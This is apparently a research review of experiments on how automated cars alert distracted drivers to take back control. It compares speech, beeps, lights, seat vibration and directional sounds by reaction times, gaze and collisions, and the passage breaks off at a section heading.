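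The researchers never measured what the drivers understood. Drivers may have put a hand on the wheel sooner because they understood the situation faster, because the instruction came earlier, because the interruption lasted longer, or because they were less willing to delay their response.

Forster and colleagues did not measure how well drivers drove after taking over. They argue that drivers who free their hands earlier have more time to take in the traffic, which should make the transition safer. The experiment shows that drivers had this extra time, but not whether they used it well.

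### What drivers thought of the speech

The advantage of speech was clearer in the drivers' ratings than in their reaction times. Sixteen of the 17 drivers preferred the system that spoke. The remaining driver said that speech could become annoying if it came too often. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the system with speech averaged 91.6, compared with 74.4 for the system with tones alone.

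Drivers filled in this questionnaire after both drives, so they were comparing two systems they knew. Their scores probably also reflect the three manoeuvres in each drive that the car handled by itself. Immediately after each takeover, the drivers answered separate questions about the display and the sound. They found the sound significantly more helpful when it included speech. They rated the display slightly less helpful in the speech drive and said they paid slightly less attention to it, but these differences were not significant.

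A related paper by Naujoks, Forster and colleagues (2016), *Speech improves human-automation cooperation in automated driving*, reports a clearer effect on visual workload. In this experiment, speech told drivers about manoeuvres the car was about to make, such as lane changes. Compared with standard information tones, speech lowered the visual workload that drivers reported and interfered less with their other tasks, and they clearly preferred it. This experiment also had 17 drivers in a motion simulator, and the paper shares three authors with the takeover paper. The two papers may describe the same drives, so it is safer not to count their ratings as independent confirmation.

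*Improving usefulness of automated driving by lowering primary task interference through HMI design*, a companion paper from 2017, covers the three manoeuvres in Forster and colleagues' drives. It reports that drivers in those situations tended to look less at both the display and the car's surroundings when they heard speech. Speech can therefore affect where drivers look, even though it did not change the first glance after a takeover request. Looking less is convenient when the car can cope by itself, since the driver can keep reading, but it could be a disadvantage during a takeover if the driver relies on the voice and checks the road less carefully.

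High ratings after a ten-minute drive are weak evidence of how drivers would feel after months of use. Forster and colleagues note that their drivers heard the system in four situations within ten minutes and did not find it a nuisance, but these drivers had come to the simulator to test a new system and knew that the drive would soon be over. Drivers may also want speech in some situations and not in others. Albers, Grabbe and colleagues therefore asked about each scenario separately when they surveyed 42 drivers who had just tried a Level 3 vehicle, in *(Don't) Talk to Me! Application of the Kano Method for Speech Outputs*.

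### Speech instead of tones in an emergency

Forster and colleagues expected speech to help partly because of an earlier experiment on handing back control. They cite Politis, Brewster and Pollick (2015), *Language-based multimodal displays for the handover of control in autonomous cars*, as evidence that speech may be better than abstract signals such as beeps. However, all the warnings in that experiment used language, in various combinations of speech, text and vibration. More urgent wording led to faster takeovers, but the experiment included no beeps to compare with speech.

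The same researchers made the comparison two years later and found that abstract signals worked better. In *Using Multimodal Displays to Signify Critical Handovers of Control to Distracted Autonomous Car Drivers* (Politis, Brewster and Pollick, 2017), 20 people, mostly students, played a card-matching game on a tablet beside a desktop driving simulator. About every half minute, the automation failed just as the car in front braked, and a warning came from either the simulator or the tablet. The researchers had told participants to brake at once.

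The abstract warnings were rapid pulses of sound, light or vibration that lasted 1.5 s. The language-based warnings used the sentence "Danger! Collision imminent. You have control!" An actress spoke it urgently in 2.7 s, a display showed it as red text, and a wristband delivered vibrations modelled on the speech. The researchers tested each type of warning in every combination of sound, vision and touch.

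Participants braked after an average of 1.11 s with abstract warnings and 1.42 s with language-based ones. They also drifted further from the middle of the lane after language-based warnings (1.23 m) than after abstract ones (0.94 m). These averages cover all the combinations, including the one in which language-based warnings did worst, where text appeared on the simulator screen while the participant was looking at the tablet. When the warnings came from the tablet, the two types were equally effective.

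Missed warnings account for part of the difference. Participants failed to respond in 14 of 1,064 trials, and Politis and colleagues recorded each miss as 10 s, the longest time available. The reported accuracy rates imply that about 11 of the misses followed language-based warnings and 3 followed abstract ones. Without these trials, the averages are roughly 1.24 s for language-based warnings and 1.06 s for abstract ones, and the gap falls from 0.31 s to 0.18 s. A missed warning is serious because nobody is then controlling the car, but it is a different problem from slow understanding.

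With every combination that included sound, participants took about 1.0 s on average to brake. The spoken sentence lasted 2.7 s, so most of them must have braked long before it ended. They had practised with all the warnings and always had to respond in the same way, so they had nothing to learn from the rest of the sentence, and the voice worked as an alarm. Forster and colleagues likewise write that, in their own results, reactions faster than the message could not be credited to its meaning.

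The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A spoken explanation can help only a driver who has time to hear it and does not already know the information it contains. Drivers with a 20 s budget and an unfamiliar display met both conditions, while players who had to brake within a second or so met neither. Politis and colleagues add that the language-based warnings may have been at a disadvantage because they were longer, and recommend testing shorter messages. They also summarise a similar result from a 2015 experiment of theirs that did not involve automated driving. People recognised abstract warnings sooner than language-based ones when nothing critical was happening, but reacted equally fast to both in a critical event.

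The 2017 experiment cannot show which stage of the response differed. Participants kept their left hand on the steering wheel throughout, so the researchers could not measure hands-on time. They recorded braking but not eye movements, and suggest eye tracking for future work. They also replaced the beeps with speech, whereas Forster and colleagues played the beeps in both drives and added speech in one.

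A long message is also risky when time is short, because drivers may wait for it to finish. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Kutchek and Jeon in which a few participants waited for a warning sound to finish before they took over, and this led to a simulated accident. Drivers may be even more inclined to wait for the end of a sentence, since its most important word can come last.

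### Reasons and instructions

The message in Forster and colleagues' experiment gave a reason (the unclear lane) and an instruction (take over soon). The researchers could not tell which one helped and recommended testing them separately in later work. Some evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Walch, Lange and colleagues, reported in *Autonomous Driving* (2015). They put 30 people in a simulated car that could not drive itself through fog. While the car drove at 80 km/h, the participants watched videos on a screen to the side, expecting to be asked about them.

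In some trials, drivers received a request to take the wheel either 4 s or 6 s before the fog. In others, they received a fog warning for 2 s and then a request to take over. Every warning and request combined a short abstract sound, speech and text. The car handed over control as soon as the driver touched the wheel, so hands-on time and takeover time were the same.

Participants took significantly longer to touch the wheel when the fog warning came before the request to take over. However, Walch and colleagues started timing at the first warning, so a driver who waited for the request would have a longer time without being slower to respond to it. The result suggests that drivers touched the wheel less promptly when given only a reason than when given an instruction. This supports the possibility that speech helped Forster and colleagues' drivers by asking them to take over sooner. The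 evidence is indirect because Walch and colleagues used speech in every condition and did not test a tone alone.

The extra information still had some value to drivers. Colley and colleagues report that participants in the fog experiment felt more comfortable with the earlier warning, even though they took longer.

Colley and colleagues examined understanding more directly in an online study with 225 people. They simulated a takeover at a construction site and varied how much information the car gave. The most basic version stated only that a takeover was necessary and how much time remained. Others added the reason, then details such as the distance to the takeover and the presence of other vehicles, and finally specific data. Some participants only saw this information, while others also heard it. Another group received no added information.

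Adding sound did not improve the participants' situation awareness. Testing Forster and colleagues' interpretation requires this kind of measurement, and the result does not support the idea that hearing the same information again improves understanding. But the participants were looking at a monitor and did not have to put down a magazine or steer a car. Sound is less useful to people who are already facing the screen, and a test of what they know does not show how quickly they learned it. They also preferred the visual version, whereas participants in the simulator strongly preferred speech, which suggests that such ratings depend heavily on the setting.

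### Replications

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no replication that compares a tone with the same tone plus speech and records both first-glance and hand times, though journals may contain one. In the earlier experiments, Politis and colleagues timed braking, and Walch and colleagues timed the first touch of the wheel and the first braking. Neither group timed the first glance, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the pattern that Forster and colleagues found across the two measures.

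Recent studies have mostly examined other questions. *When Context Dominates* (2026) uses an auditory prompt to tell drivers to take over and varies the hazard (for example, a pedestrian appearing suddenly or a crash ahead) and the mental load of the non-driving task. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) concerns reminders that combine smells with sounds.

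*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) comes closest to addressing the unanswered question about content. It compares signals that instruct the driver, signals that inform the driver and a baseline, using visual displays and nine vibrating elements in the seat. This design can separate the effect of an instruction from that of an explanation without using speech. The study measures the time to the first steering or braking input and the time to a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel. It also measures takeover quality, which Forster and colleagues did not, by how abruptly the car accelerates, brakes or swerves after the takeover.

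## Experiments that compare sound with lights, vibration or no alert

Forster and colleagues played beeps in both drives. Other researchers have replaced the sound with a light, a symbol or a vibrating seat, and a few have compared an alert with no alert.

People see fine detail only close to the point they are looking at, so a driver who is reading can miss a visual alert. Drivers can notice sounds and vibrations wherever they are looking, and Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over again*, call these alerts "gaze-free". Müller and Abendroth (2022), in *Übernahmeaufforderungen beim hochautomatisierten Fahren mit fahrfremden Tätigkeiten*, add that people can process a sound and a visual task in parallel. This idea comes from multiple resource theory, which holds that seeing and hearing use partly separate mental resources. By the same reasoning, a beep should work less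 well for a driver who is on the phone.

### A flashing symbol with and without a tone

*The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving* (Naujoks, Mai and Neukum, 2014) compared a silent alert with the same alert plus a tone. Sixteen drivers read articles from a news magazine while a simulated car drove them along a congested motorway at 50 km/h. When the car needed help, a symbol meaning "take the wheel" flashed five times a second on the centre console until the driver did so. Eight of the drivers also heard a one-second tone.

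Each driver faced three situations: lane markings that ended on a straight road, temporary markings at roadworks, and a bend where the car handed back control for no obvious reason. The car requested a takeover just as the automation reached its limit, so drivers had no time budget. Naujoks and colleagues left out five cases in which drivers already had their hands on the wheel.

| Hands-on time | Symbol only (21 responses) | Symbol and tone (22 responses) |
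|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.10 s | 0.81 s |
| Median | 2.04 s | 1.99 s |
| Mean | 6.19 s | 2.29 s |
| 95th percentile | 20.95 s | 5.57 s |

The difference between the means is statistically significant, and later papers cite it. For example, *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task* (Griffith, Akkem and colleagues, 2023) cites an average reduction of 3.9 s. But the medians, which divide the faster half of the responses from the slower half, differ by only 0.05 s, so few drivers can have gained close to 3.9 s.

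The tone reduced the average reaction time almost entirely by shortening the slow responses. With the silent symbol, the median was 2.04 s but the mean was 6.19 s, so the ten slowest responses must have averaged more than 10 s. With the tone, the slower half averaged less than 5 s. The slowest one or two drivers without a tone took about 21 s to touch the wheel, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 290 m.

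Missed alerts would produce this pattern. Drivers who noticed the symbol would have reacted about as fast as those who heard the tone, while those who missed it would have kept reading until something else, perhaps the movement of the car, drew their attention to the road. This is an inference, because Naujoks and colleagues did not time glances. Some drivers may also have seen the symbol but thought it could wait because no sound came with it. Nobody can react to a flashing symbol in 0.10 s, so at least one driver in the silent group was probably already reaching for the wheel.

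The drivers who heard the tone also stayed closer to the middle of the lane. During the 30 s after the request, the car's largest deviation from the lane centre averaged 0.84 m without the tone and 0.43 m with it. The medians were 0.71 m and 0.40 m, so the difference did not depend on one or two extreme cases. The standard deviation of the car's position, which measures weaving, averaged 0.30 m without the tone and 0.15 m with it. These figures do not show that the tone made anyone steer more skilfully, because the 30 s included the time before drivers touched the wheel, which was most of that period for the slowest drivers.

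Two drivers drifted into the next lane on the bend because they took over too late, but Naujoks and colleagues do not report which alert those drivers had. The tone's advantage looked larger at the roadworks and on the bend than on the straight road, but with so few drivers, the statistical test found no reliable difference between the situations. The result may also depend on where the symbol was. Naujoks and colleagues suggest that a head-up display or a strip of lights might get drivers' attention better than a screen in the centre console.

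### How soon drivers look up

Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter (2017), in *Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests*, timed drivers' first glance and placed the lights where drivers were likely to see them. They divided 101 people into three groups. While the simulated car drove at 120 km/h, one group read newspaper articles on a tablet, another watched an episode of a comedy series, and the third simulated a phone call by playing a guessing game with the experimenter over a hands-free intercom.

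Each person received six takeover requests. Two used three small flashing lights, two used a pair of beeps, and two used 48 vibrating motors in the seat. All three alerts had the same rhythm and lasted 0.58 s. For people who were reading or watching videos, two of the lights were beside the tablet. The hazards, such as a closed lane or the end of a traffic jam, were always more than 10 s away.

| Mean time from the takeover request (standard deviation) | Lights | Beeps | Seat vibration |
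|---|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road (reading and video groups) | 1.94 s (1.36) | 1.57 s (0.49) | 1.44 s (0.48) |
| First slight turn of the wheel (0.25 degrees) | 2.29 s (1.71) | 1.54 s (0.63) | 1.47 s (0.49) |
| First deliberate turn of the wheel (2 degrees) | 5.93 s (2.59) | 5.29 s (2.25) | 5.48 s (2.30) |

Drivers looked at the road 0.37 s sooner after beeps than after lights, a statistically significant difference. This is direct evidence that sound can speed up attention allocation. It contradicts the claim that auditory alerts speed up only information processing, but it does not contradict Forster and colleagues' own data.

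The seat vibration worked about as well as the beeps, so the beeps' advantage over lights probably comes from something sound and vibration share, such as being hard to overlook. Petermeijer and colleagues suggest that drivers may have overlooked the lights, even though these were close to the tablet, or found them less urgent than a loud beep or a shaking seat.

The spread of the times supports the first explanation. First-glance times varied almost three times as much with lights as with beeps, which suggests that some drivers looked very late, just as some responded late to the silent symbol. The lights flashed only twice, so a driver who missed both flashes had no more to notice. Petermeijer and colleagues report no medians for the first glance, so the typical driver may have gained less than 0.37 s.

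The experiment may also understate how much sound helps people watching a video, because the experimenter paused the video at each request. The frozen picture alerted drivers that something had happened, including when the request came with lights.

According to Petermeijer and colleagues, the advantage of beeps and vibration seemed to diminish later in the takeover, since the times to the first deliberate turn did not differ significantly. However, drivers made that turn an average of 0.64 s sooner with beeps than with lights, a larger gap than for the first glance. The turn times also varied much more from driver to driver, partly because the hazard was more than 10 s away and nobody had to swerve quickly. That variation makes a gap of this size harder to detect, so the experiment does not show whether the time saved at the start lasted until the manoeuvre. It also did not measure steering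 quality or collisions.

The effect of the alert on steering times did not depend significantly on what the driver was doing, although Petermeijer and colleagues had expected beeps to work less well during the phone call. Callers made their first slight turn of the wheel after 1.63 s on average, compared with 1.71 s for readers and 1.94 s for video watchers, but these differences were not significant.

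This result is less reassuring about phone calls than it seems. The callers had nothing to look at inside the car and were usually already watching the road, so 94% of their first-glance times were missing. The beeps were also loud, at about 81 dB, and quieter ones might have been harder to notice during a conversation. Petermeijer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mohebbi and colleagues in which people driving manually while talking on a phone reacted faster to vibrating collision warnings than to audible ones.

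How quickly drivers first look at the road also depends on where they are looking before the alert. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, drivers took around 2 s to look at the road after a takeover request. When the car had asked them 30 s earlier to monitor the road, most took no more than 0.5 s, presumably because many were already looking ahead. Comparing alerts is therefore fair only if drivers are equally distracted before each one.

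### Drivers who are already watching the road

If sound helps mainly by alerting drivers who are looking away from the road, its advantage should disappear when drivers are facing the road. Two experiments fit this prediction.

In *Multimodal Cue Combinations*, Huang, Steele and colleagues asked 16 students to press the brake as quickly as possible whenever they noticed a signal. The signals were a red circle on the simulator's main screen, a series of beeps, a vibrating belt, and every combination of the three. The students had no reading or video to distract them. In half the trials they also had to identify road signs, which kept their eyes on the same screen as the red circle.

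The students braked after 1.19 s on average with beeps alone, the slowest result, and after 0.97 s with the circle alone. The combination of circle, beeps and vibration was fastest, at 0.73 s. Huang and colleagues suggest that the students needed slightly longer to pick out the beeps from the simulated wind and tyre noise. A signal arrived about every 15 s and always called for the same response, so the experiment measured how fast people detect a signal they expect. The students did not have to avoid anything, and the researchers did not measure how well they drove.

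In the second experiment, reported in *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2024), visitors to two job fairs put on virtual-reality headsets and took a simulated ride with 12 sudden hazards, such as animals, pedestrians and landslides. The analysis covered 157 people. One group heard a voice say "warning", another saw a red triangle on the windscreen and red frames around the hazards, a third received both alerts, and a fourth received none. The researchers do not mention any non-driving task.

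Reaction time ended at the driver's first marked change in steering, braking or acceleration. Drivers reacted faster with the visual alert than with no alert, whether or not the voice accompanied it, but the voice alone did not shorten reaction time. The visual alert had an advantage in this comparison because its red frames showed drivers where the hazard was, while the single spoken word did not.

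The voice still helped people avoid collisions. In a statistical model that also accounted for whether people saw the hazard, the odds of avoiding a crash were about twice as high with the voice as with no alert, and only slightly higher with the visual alerts than with the voice. People in all three alert groups also looked at the hazards for longer in total than people with no alert. The voice may have led people to examine the hazard more carefully and choose a better response without responding sooner, a benefit that reaction times alone would not show.

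These results may be less certain than they appear. The model treated 1,884 encounters as independent observations, although each person contributed 12 of them. For reaction times and gaze, Huang and colleagues used a test designed for repeated measurements of the same people, but their four groups contained different people.

### Vibration and combined alerts

Cars can also combine alerts so that one reaches the driver if another fails. In *Take-over again*, Petermeijer and colleagues compared beeps, seat vibration and both together, without any visual alert. Twenty-four people searched for the largest circle among many on a tablet while the car drove at 120 km/h. A stationary car then appeared in their lane, and the alert gave them about 7 s to avoid it. The researchers did not time glances, and they inferred when drivers first touched the steering wheel from the wheel's movement.

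On average, drivers touched the wheel after 1.83 s with beeps, 1.92 s with vibration and 1.67 s with both. Only the difference between vibration and the combination was significant, so the experiment does not show that adding vibration to beeps makes drivers touch the wheel sooner. The type of alert made no significant difference to when drivers braked or changed lanes.

Every driver avoided the stationary car. The road was otherwise empty and drivers could move into either neighbouring lane, so the task was too easy to show whether one alert led to safer driving than another. Petermeijer and colleagues argue that 0.2 s could still matter in a real emergency. A car braking at 8 m/s² loses about 6 km/h in that time, which affects how severe a crash is.

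Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, tested all seven combinations of light, sound and vibration on 24 students who were playing a spot-the-difference game. The students processed information and took over faster when the alert included vibration. Before the test, each student adjusted the sound and the vibration until they seemed as intense as the light. Most of the other experiments did not do this, so their results may partly reflect differences in the strength of the alerts, such as 48 vibrating motors compared with three small lights.

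A more recent experiment found much less favourable results for vibration without sound. Wang, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles*, had 30 people watch a television series on a phone while a simulated car drove through a city at 50 km/h. Seven seconds before it would hit an obstacle, such as a pedestrian or a crashed car, the car asked them to take over. The sound was a spoken sentence, "Please take over the vehicle immediately". The display behind the steering wheel showed a similar request in red text, and a massage cushion on the seat provided the vibration.

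| Alert | Reaction time | Execution time | Failed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display, speech and vibration | 0.99 s | 2.07 s | 1 of 29 |
| Display and speech | 1.43 s | 2.12 s | 2 of 28 |
| Speech and vibration | 1.54 s | 2.01 s | 2 of 29 |
| Display and vibration, no speech | 2.82 s | 3.51 s | 8 of 28 |

Wang and colleagues measured "reaction time" until participants had looked up from the video and begun to act, so it combines attention allocation with at least part of information processing. "Execution time" covered the movement that followed, until participants held the wheel and pressed the brake. Without speech, the two times totaled 6.33 s on average, which left less than a second before impact.

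Execution times were about 1.4 s longer with the alerts that did not include speech, which suggests that speech did more than make people look up sooner. Without it, people may have felt the cushion vibrate and started to move before they knew what they had to do, then hesitated while they looked for the reason on the display. They did not know beforehand how the car would alert them, which could explain why vibration did so much worse here than in the experiments with 48 motors or a vibrating belt, where people knew better what to expect. Because the sound was speech, the experiment cannot show whether a plain beep would have helped as much.

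In this case, slower responses went with worse outcomes. People failed in 29% of takeovers without speech, compared with 6% for the other three alerts combined. They came within one second of a collision in 10 of 28 takeovers without speech and in 11 of 86 with it. Wang and colleagues excluded six trials as errors, including at least one failure to take over, so these figures may slightly understate the failures.

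The study's statistics on braking are less trustworthy. It reports a significant difference in how hard people braked, but the test value given (0.661) is far too small to be significant. The ranks reported for the time left before a collision are also impossible with 114 takeovers. The counts of failures and near-collisions do not depend on these tests.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*, added the smell of peppermint to a beep. Every participant heard the beep, so the experiment can show only the effect of adding scent to sound. Technical problems left 33 usable takeovers from 18 people. Participants noticed the scent in 8 of 13 cases when the experimenter released it with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when the experimenter released it 3 s before. The researchers treat any differences in driving as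 ideas to test in later experiments.

### A sound loud enough to startle

Griffith and colleagues studied motor readiness more than attention. A very loud, sudden sound can make a person start an already prepared movement sooner than they otherwise would. Earlier researchers had observed this in simple movements, such as bending the ankle, and Griffith and colleagues tested whether it also happens when someone reaches for a steering wheel.

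Fourteen adults and 14 teenagers sat in a driver's seat mounted on a sled, with their hands in their laps or on a phone. The sled jerked sideways, as a car does in an emergency swerve, and they had to turn the wheel to a marked position as fast as possible. In half of these trials, a 105 dB sound played for 0.04 s, starting 0.25 s before the sled moved. In some other trials, the sound played but the sled didn't move, so that people would not react to the noise alone.

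| Mean time from the start of the sled's movement | Without the sound | With the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Hand leaves the lap or phone | 0.194 s | 0.169 s |
| Hand on the wheel, adults | 0.470 s | 0.435 s |
| Hand on the wheel, not texting | 0.447 s | 0.412 s |
| Hand on the wheel, texting | 0.482 s | 0.478 s |

The sound made people lift their hands 0.025 s sooner on average. It also made adults touch the wheel sooner, but not teenagers. People who were texting most resemble drivers who need a takeover request, and they reached the wheel hardly any sooner with the sound. The sound did not significantly change when people finished turning the wheel.

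These times are far shorter than those in the simulator experiments because people knew exactly what to do and felt the sled move. They are also measured from the sled's movement, not from the sound. The hand left the lap about 0.42 s after the sound, so a head start of 0.25 s gained people only a tenth of that time. Griffith and colleagues did not record glances, and the sled's movement was itself a signal in every trial, with or without the sound.

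This analysis did not cover steering accuracy, but Griffith and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by their group in which the startling sound made adults steer more accurately. They suggest playing the sound after an ordinary warning, once the driver is ready to act.

### Quicker hands and safer manoeuvres

An alert can get drivers' hands on the wheel sooner without helping them avoid a hazard. In *Effect of Alert Presentation Mode and Hazard Direction on Driver Takeover*, Cortens, Nonnecke and Trick gave 87 young drivers Sudoku puzzles to solve, then 2.5 s to avoid roadworks or another vehicle heading towards their lane. All the drivers heard a buzzing alert, and some also had a head-up display that showed where the danger was.

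Drivers who had the display as well as the sound gripped the wheel 0.27 s sooner on average than drivers who had only the sound, but they took evasive action only slightly more often (in 81.75% of cases, compared with 80.30%). The time between gripping the wheel and responding to the hazard did not differ significantly either. The kind of hazard had a much larger effect on whether drivers took evasive action. Almost 99% did so at the roadworks, but only 65% did when a vehicle came from the right. Cortens and colleagues had no working eye tracker, so they could not tell whether drivers had looked at the display, the hazard or both.

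The visual part of an alert can also distract drivers from the road. Huang and Pitts describe an experiment by Roche and colleagues in which drivers had to change lanes after a takeover request. Drivers who heard only a spoken alert steered more steadily than those who received text with sound. Huang and Pitts also report that drivers in the 2017 card-game experiment by Politis and colleagues strayed furthest from their lane position when the warning was purely visual.

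Huang and Pitts also varied how much time drivers had to take over. Drivers took over faster with 4 s than with 7 s, but drove less well afterwards. Gold and colleagues found the same pattern in 2013 when drivers had less time.

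## Experiments on the direction and timing of sounds

A beep from every speaker when the automation reaches its limit signals only that something needs attention. Playing the same beep from one side can also indicate a direction, and playing it earlier can give the driver more time to respond.

The direction and timing of a sound should affect different parts of the reaction. A directional sound should shorten information processing, because drivers have less of the scene to search and may know which way to steer before they see anything. It should not change when they look up, because they hear a beep from the left no sooner than a beep from both sides. An early sound lets drivers look up, take in the traffic and reach for the wheel before they have to act, so they have less left to do at the critical moment, even if no step is faster. Whether that counts as a shorter reaction depends on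 when the researchers start timing.

### One word before the road appears

Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, varied both the direction and the timing of warning sounds. Forty-eight drivers at the University of Leeds used a simulated Level 2 car that required them to keep their hands on the wheel. The car drove itself at 60 mph in the middle of three lanes for 4 s, and then all the screens went grey for at least 4 s. When the picture returned, the automation was off, a stationary vehicle blocked the lane 3 s ahead and a truck was overtaking on one side. Drivers had to swerve to the other side.

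Drivers heard one word through headphones, either "Left" in the left ear, "Right" in the right ear, or "Look" in both. The word came 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 s before the picture returned. "Left" and "Right" named the free lane in one drive and the truck's lane in another. Drivers knew which meaning applied and practised it 12 times before each drive.

| Leeds results | Free lane named | Truck's lane named | "Look" |
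|---|---|---|---|
| First steering movement (2 degrees) after the picture returned | 0.51 s | 0.55 s | 0.93 s |
| First movement in the correct direction | 93.8% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 3.59 m/s² | 3.68 m/s² | 4.33 m/s² |

A directional word saved about 0.4 s. The drivers already had their hands on the wheel and had no other task to look at, so most of this gain must have come from working out faster which way to go. But the setting favoured directional words. Every trial required a swerve, so drivers only needed to know whether to go left or right, and the word gave them that. A driver who also has to find out whether to brake, or whether anything is wrong, would probably gain less.

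Drivers also started steering sooner when they heard the word earlier, and this effect was much larger for "Left" and "Right" than for "Look". The times in the next table are estimates calculated from the averages and percentage changes in the published statistical model.

| Estimated time to the first steering movement | Word and picture together | Word 0.6 s earlier, timed from the picture | Word 0.6 s earlier, timed from the word |
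|---|---|---|---|
| Free lane named | 0.75 s | 0.35 s | 0.95 s |
| Truck's lane named | 0.77 s | 0.39 s | 0.99 s |
| "Look" | 1.02 s | 0.85 s | 1.45 s |

Arabian and colleagues attribute the gain to visual dominance. In laboratory experiments, people who see a light and hear a tone at the same time tend to respond to the light and neglect the tone, and a gap between the two weakens this tendency. The Leeds team therefore suggests that cars play a directional sound slightly before showing the matching picture on a display.

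A simpler explanation for the results is that drivers who hear the word earlier have more time to use it. Hearing the word 0.6 s before the picture brought the steering movement forward by only 0.4 s, measured from the picture, so the experiment provides no evidence that drivers processed the word faster when it came alone. The recommendation also depends on which signal reaction time is measured from. If a car could give both signals at once, delaying the picture by 0.6 s would push the first steering movement back from about 0.75 s to 0.95 s after the first signal. This comparison is rough because the experiment delayed the view of the road itself, not a symbol on a display. Playing the sound early is useful when the car detects the problem before the driver can see it.

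### Where drivers looked

The eye-tracking results are in a later paper by Arabian, Goodridge and colleagues, *Guiding drivers’ attention to the right place at the right time*. The participants' ages, mileages and ethics approval number match those in the first paper, so both papers describe the same experiment and their results are not independent. The later paper adds that the drivers were also tested with beeps in one or both ears, and that beeps and words gave similar results. Drivers therefore did not need a spoken word, at least when they knew what the side of the beep meant.

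| Estimates for the 3 s after the picture returned | Free lane named | Truck's lane named | "Look" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers looked at the mirror on the free side | 14.7% of trials | 8.5% | 22.7% |
| Drivers looked at the mirror on the truck's side | 4.4% of trials | 11.3% | 24.5% |
| First look at the free-side mirror | 0.60 s | 0.76 s | 0.73 s |
| First look at the truck in the mirror | 0.62 s | 0.53 s | 0.58 s |

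The directional words mainly made drivers check the mirrors less. When the word named the free lane, drivers looked in that lane's mirror in only about one trial in seven. When they did check a mirror, they looked towards the named side slightly sooner, by 0.13 s for the free lane and 0.05 s for the truck. Much of the 0.4 s they gained in steering may therefore have come from skipping a check. Arabian and colleagues suggest that drivers trusted the informative warnings more, or shifted their attention without moving their eyes.

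Skipping the check did no harm in this experiment because the word was always right. On a real road, the car's sensors could miss a motorcycle in the recommended lane, and a driver who relied only on the word would miss it too.

In *Ipsilateral and contralateral warnings*, De Winter, Hu and Petermeijer (2022) describe an experiment at TU Delft in which 34 people watched animated clips of a motorway. The clips lasted 1, 3 or 6 s and ended just before a collision with a stationary car. Another car was overtaking on one side, and participants pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the safe lane. As each clip began, they heard "Go left" or "Go right", "Danger left" or "Danger right", or four beeps. One in five of the spoken warnings was deliberately wrong.

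The directional words helped participants choose more accurately in some of the 1 s clips and faster in the longer clips. In the 1 s clips with the free lane on the right, 87% of responses were correct with "Go", 84% with "Danger" and 58% with beeps. In most of the failures with beeps, participants pressed nothing in time. In the 1 s clips with the free lane on the left, the words made no significant difference to accuracy. In the longer clips, participants decided faster with the words but not more accurately, probably because the overtaking car was still far behind at the start and the words revealed what was about to happen.

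The sounds did not change where participants looked. Their eyes reached the first object, usually the stationary car or the overtaking one, 0.20 to 0.25 s after the clip began. The spoken phrase lasted about 0.6 s and ended with "left" or "right", so that word came too late to direct the first look. The second and third looks also followed the traffic and not the sound. These later looks are better evidence that the sounds had no effect on gaze, although in the 1 s clips participants looked a second time in only about 35% of trials.

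The Leeds and Delft results agree more than they first appear to. In Delft, the sound and the picture began almost together, and drivers looked straight ahead first. Drivers in Leeds did the same when the two began together, and looked directly at the mirrors only when the word came before the picture. A sudden view of traffic seems to draw drivers' eyes before a simultaneous sound can direct them. In both experiments, the directional sound still helped people choose a side.

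### Drivers who have to look up first

The Leeds and Delft participants were already facing the screen. In *Effect of Directional Auditory Takeover Request on Takeover Behavior and Eye Movement* (2023), Ma, Guo and colleagues instead tested 24 people who were watching videos on a phone in a simulated Level 3 car at 50 km/h. When the car was 7 s from an accident ahead, it beeped for 3 s. At the same moment, a second hazard appeared, either a two-wheeler crossing a junction or a car overtaking on a bend. The beeps came either from the direction of this second hazard or from no particular direction.

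| Mean time from the takeover request | Junction, ordinary beeps | Junction, directional beeps | Bend, ordinary beeps | Bend, directional beeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the second hazard | 2.11 s | 1.61 s | 2.29 s | 1.69 s |
| Takeover time | 2.23 s | 1.99 s | 2.36 s | 2.03 s |

With directional beeps, drivers first looked at the hazard 0.5 to 0.6 s earlier than with ordinary beeps and took over 0.2 to 0.3 s earlier. The average takeover came only about 0.1 s after the average first look with ordinary beeps, compared with more than 0.3 s with directional beeps. Hardly anyone can respond to a hazard within 0.1 s of seeing it, so many drivers who heard ordinary beeps had probably started to steer or brake before they saw the hazard. Drivers collided in 3 of 48 takeovers with directional beeps and 16 of 48 with ordinary ones, though the difference was statistically significant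 only on the bend.

Ma and colleagues report identical test statistics for the first look at the hazard and for the takeover time, presumably by mistake. The values fit the takeover times but are too small for the reported differences in first looks, so the error probably understates the evidence that the sounds affected when drivers looked at the hazard. The researchers did not report first-glance time, which is when drivers first looked at the road, and they had told drivers to look up as soon as they heard the beeps. The half-second gain could therefore have come entirely from a shorter search of the scene after drivers looked up, as one would expect from a directional sound.

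Arabian's (2026) thesis, *Guiding Drivers' Visual Attention during Transition from Vehicle Automation*, pooled earlier studies and likewise found that drivers looked at a hazard sooner when the takeover request indicated its location. However, *The Effect of Auditory Stimulus on Gazing Behavior in Driving Assistance Systems* reports that sound drew people's gaze to a target sooner only under some conditions, and concludes that people also need a reason to look there.

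### Does the sound mark the danger or the way out?

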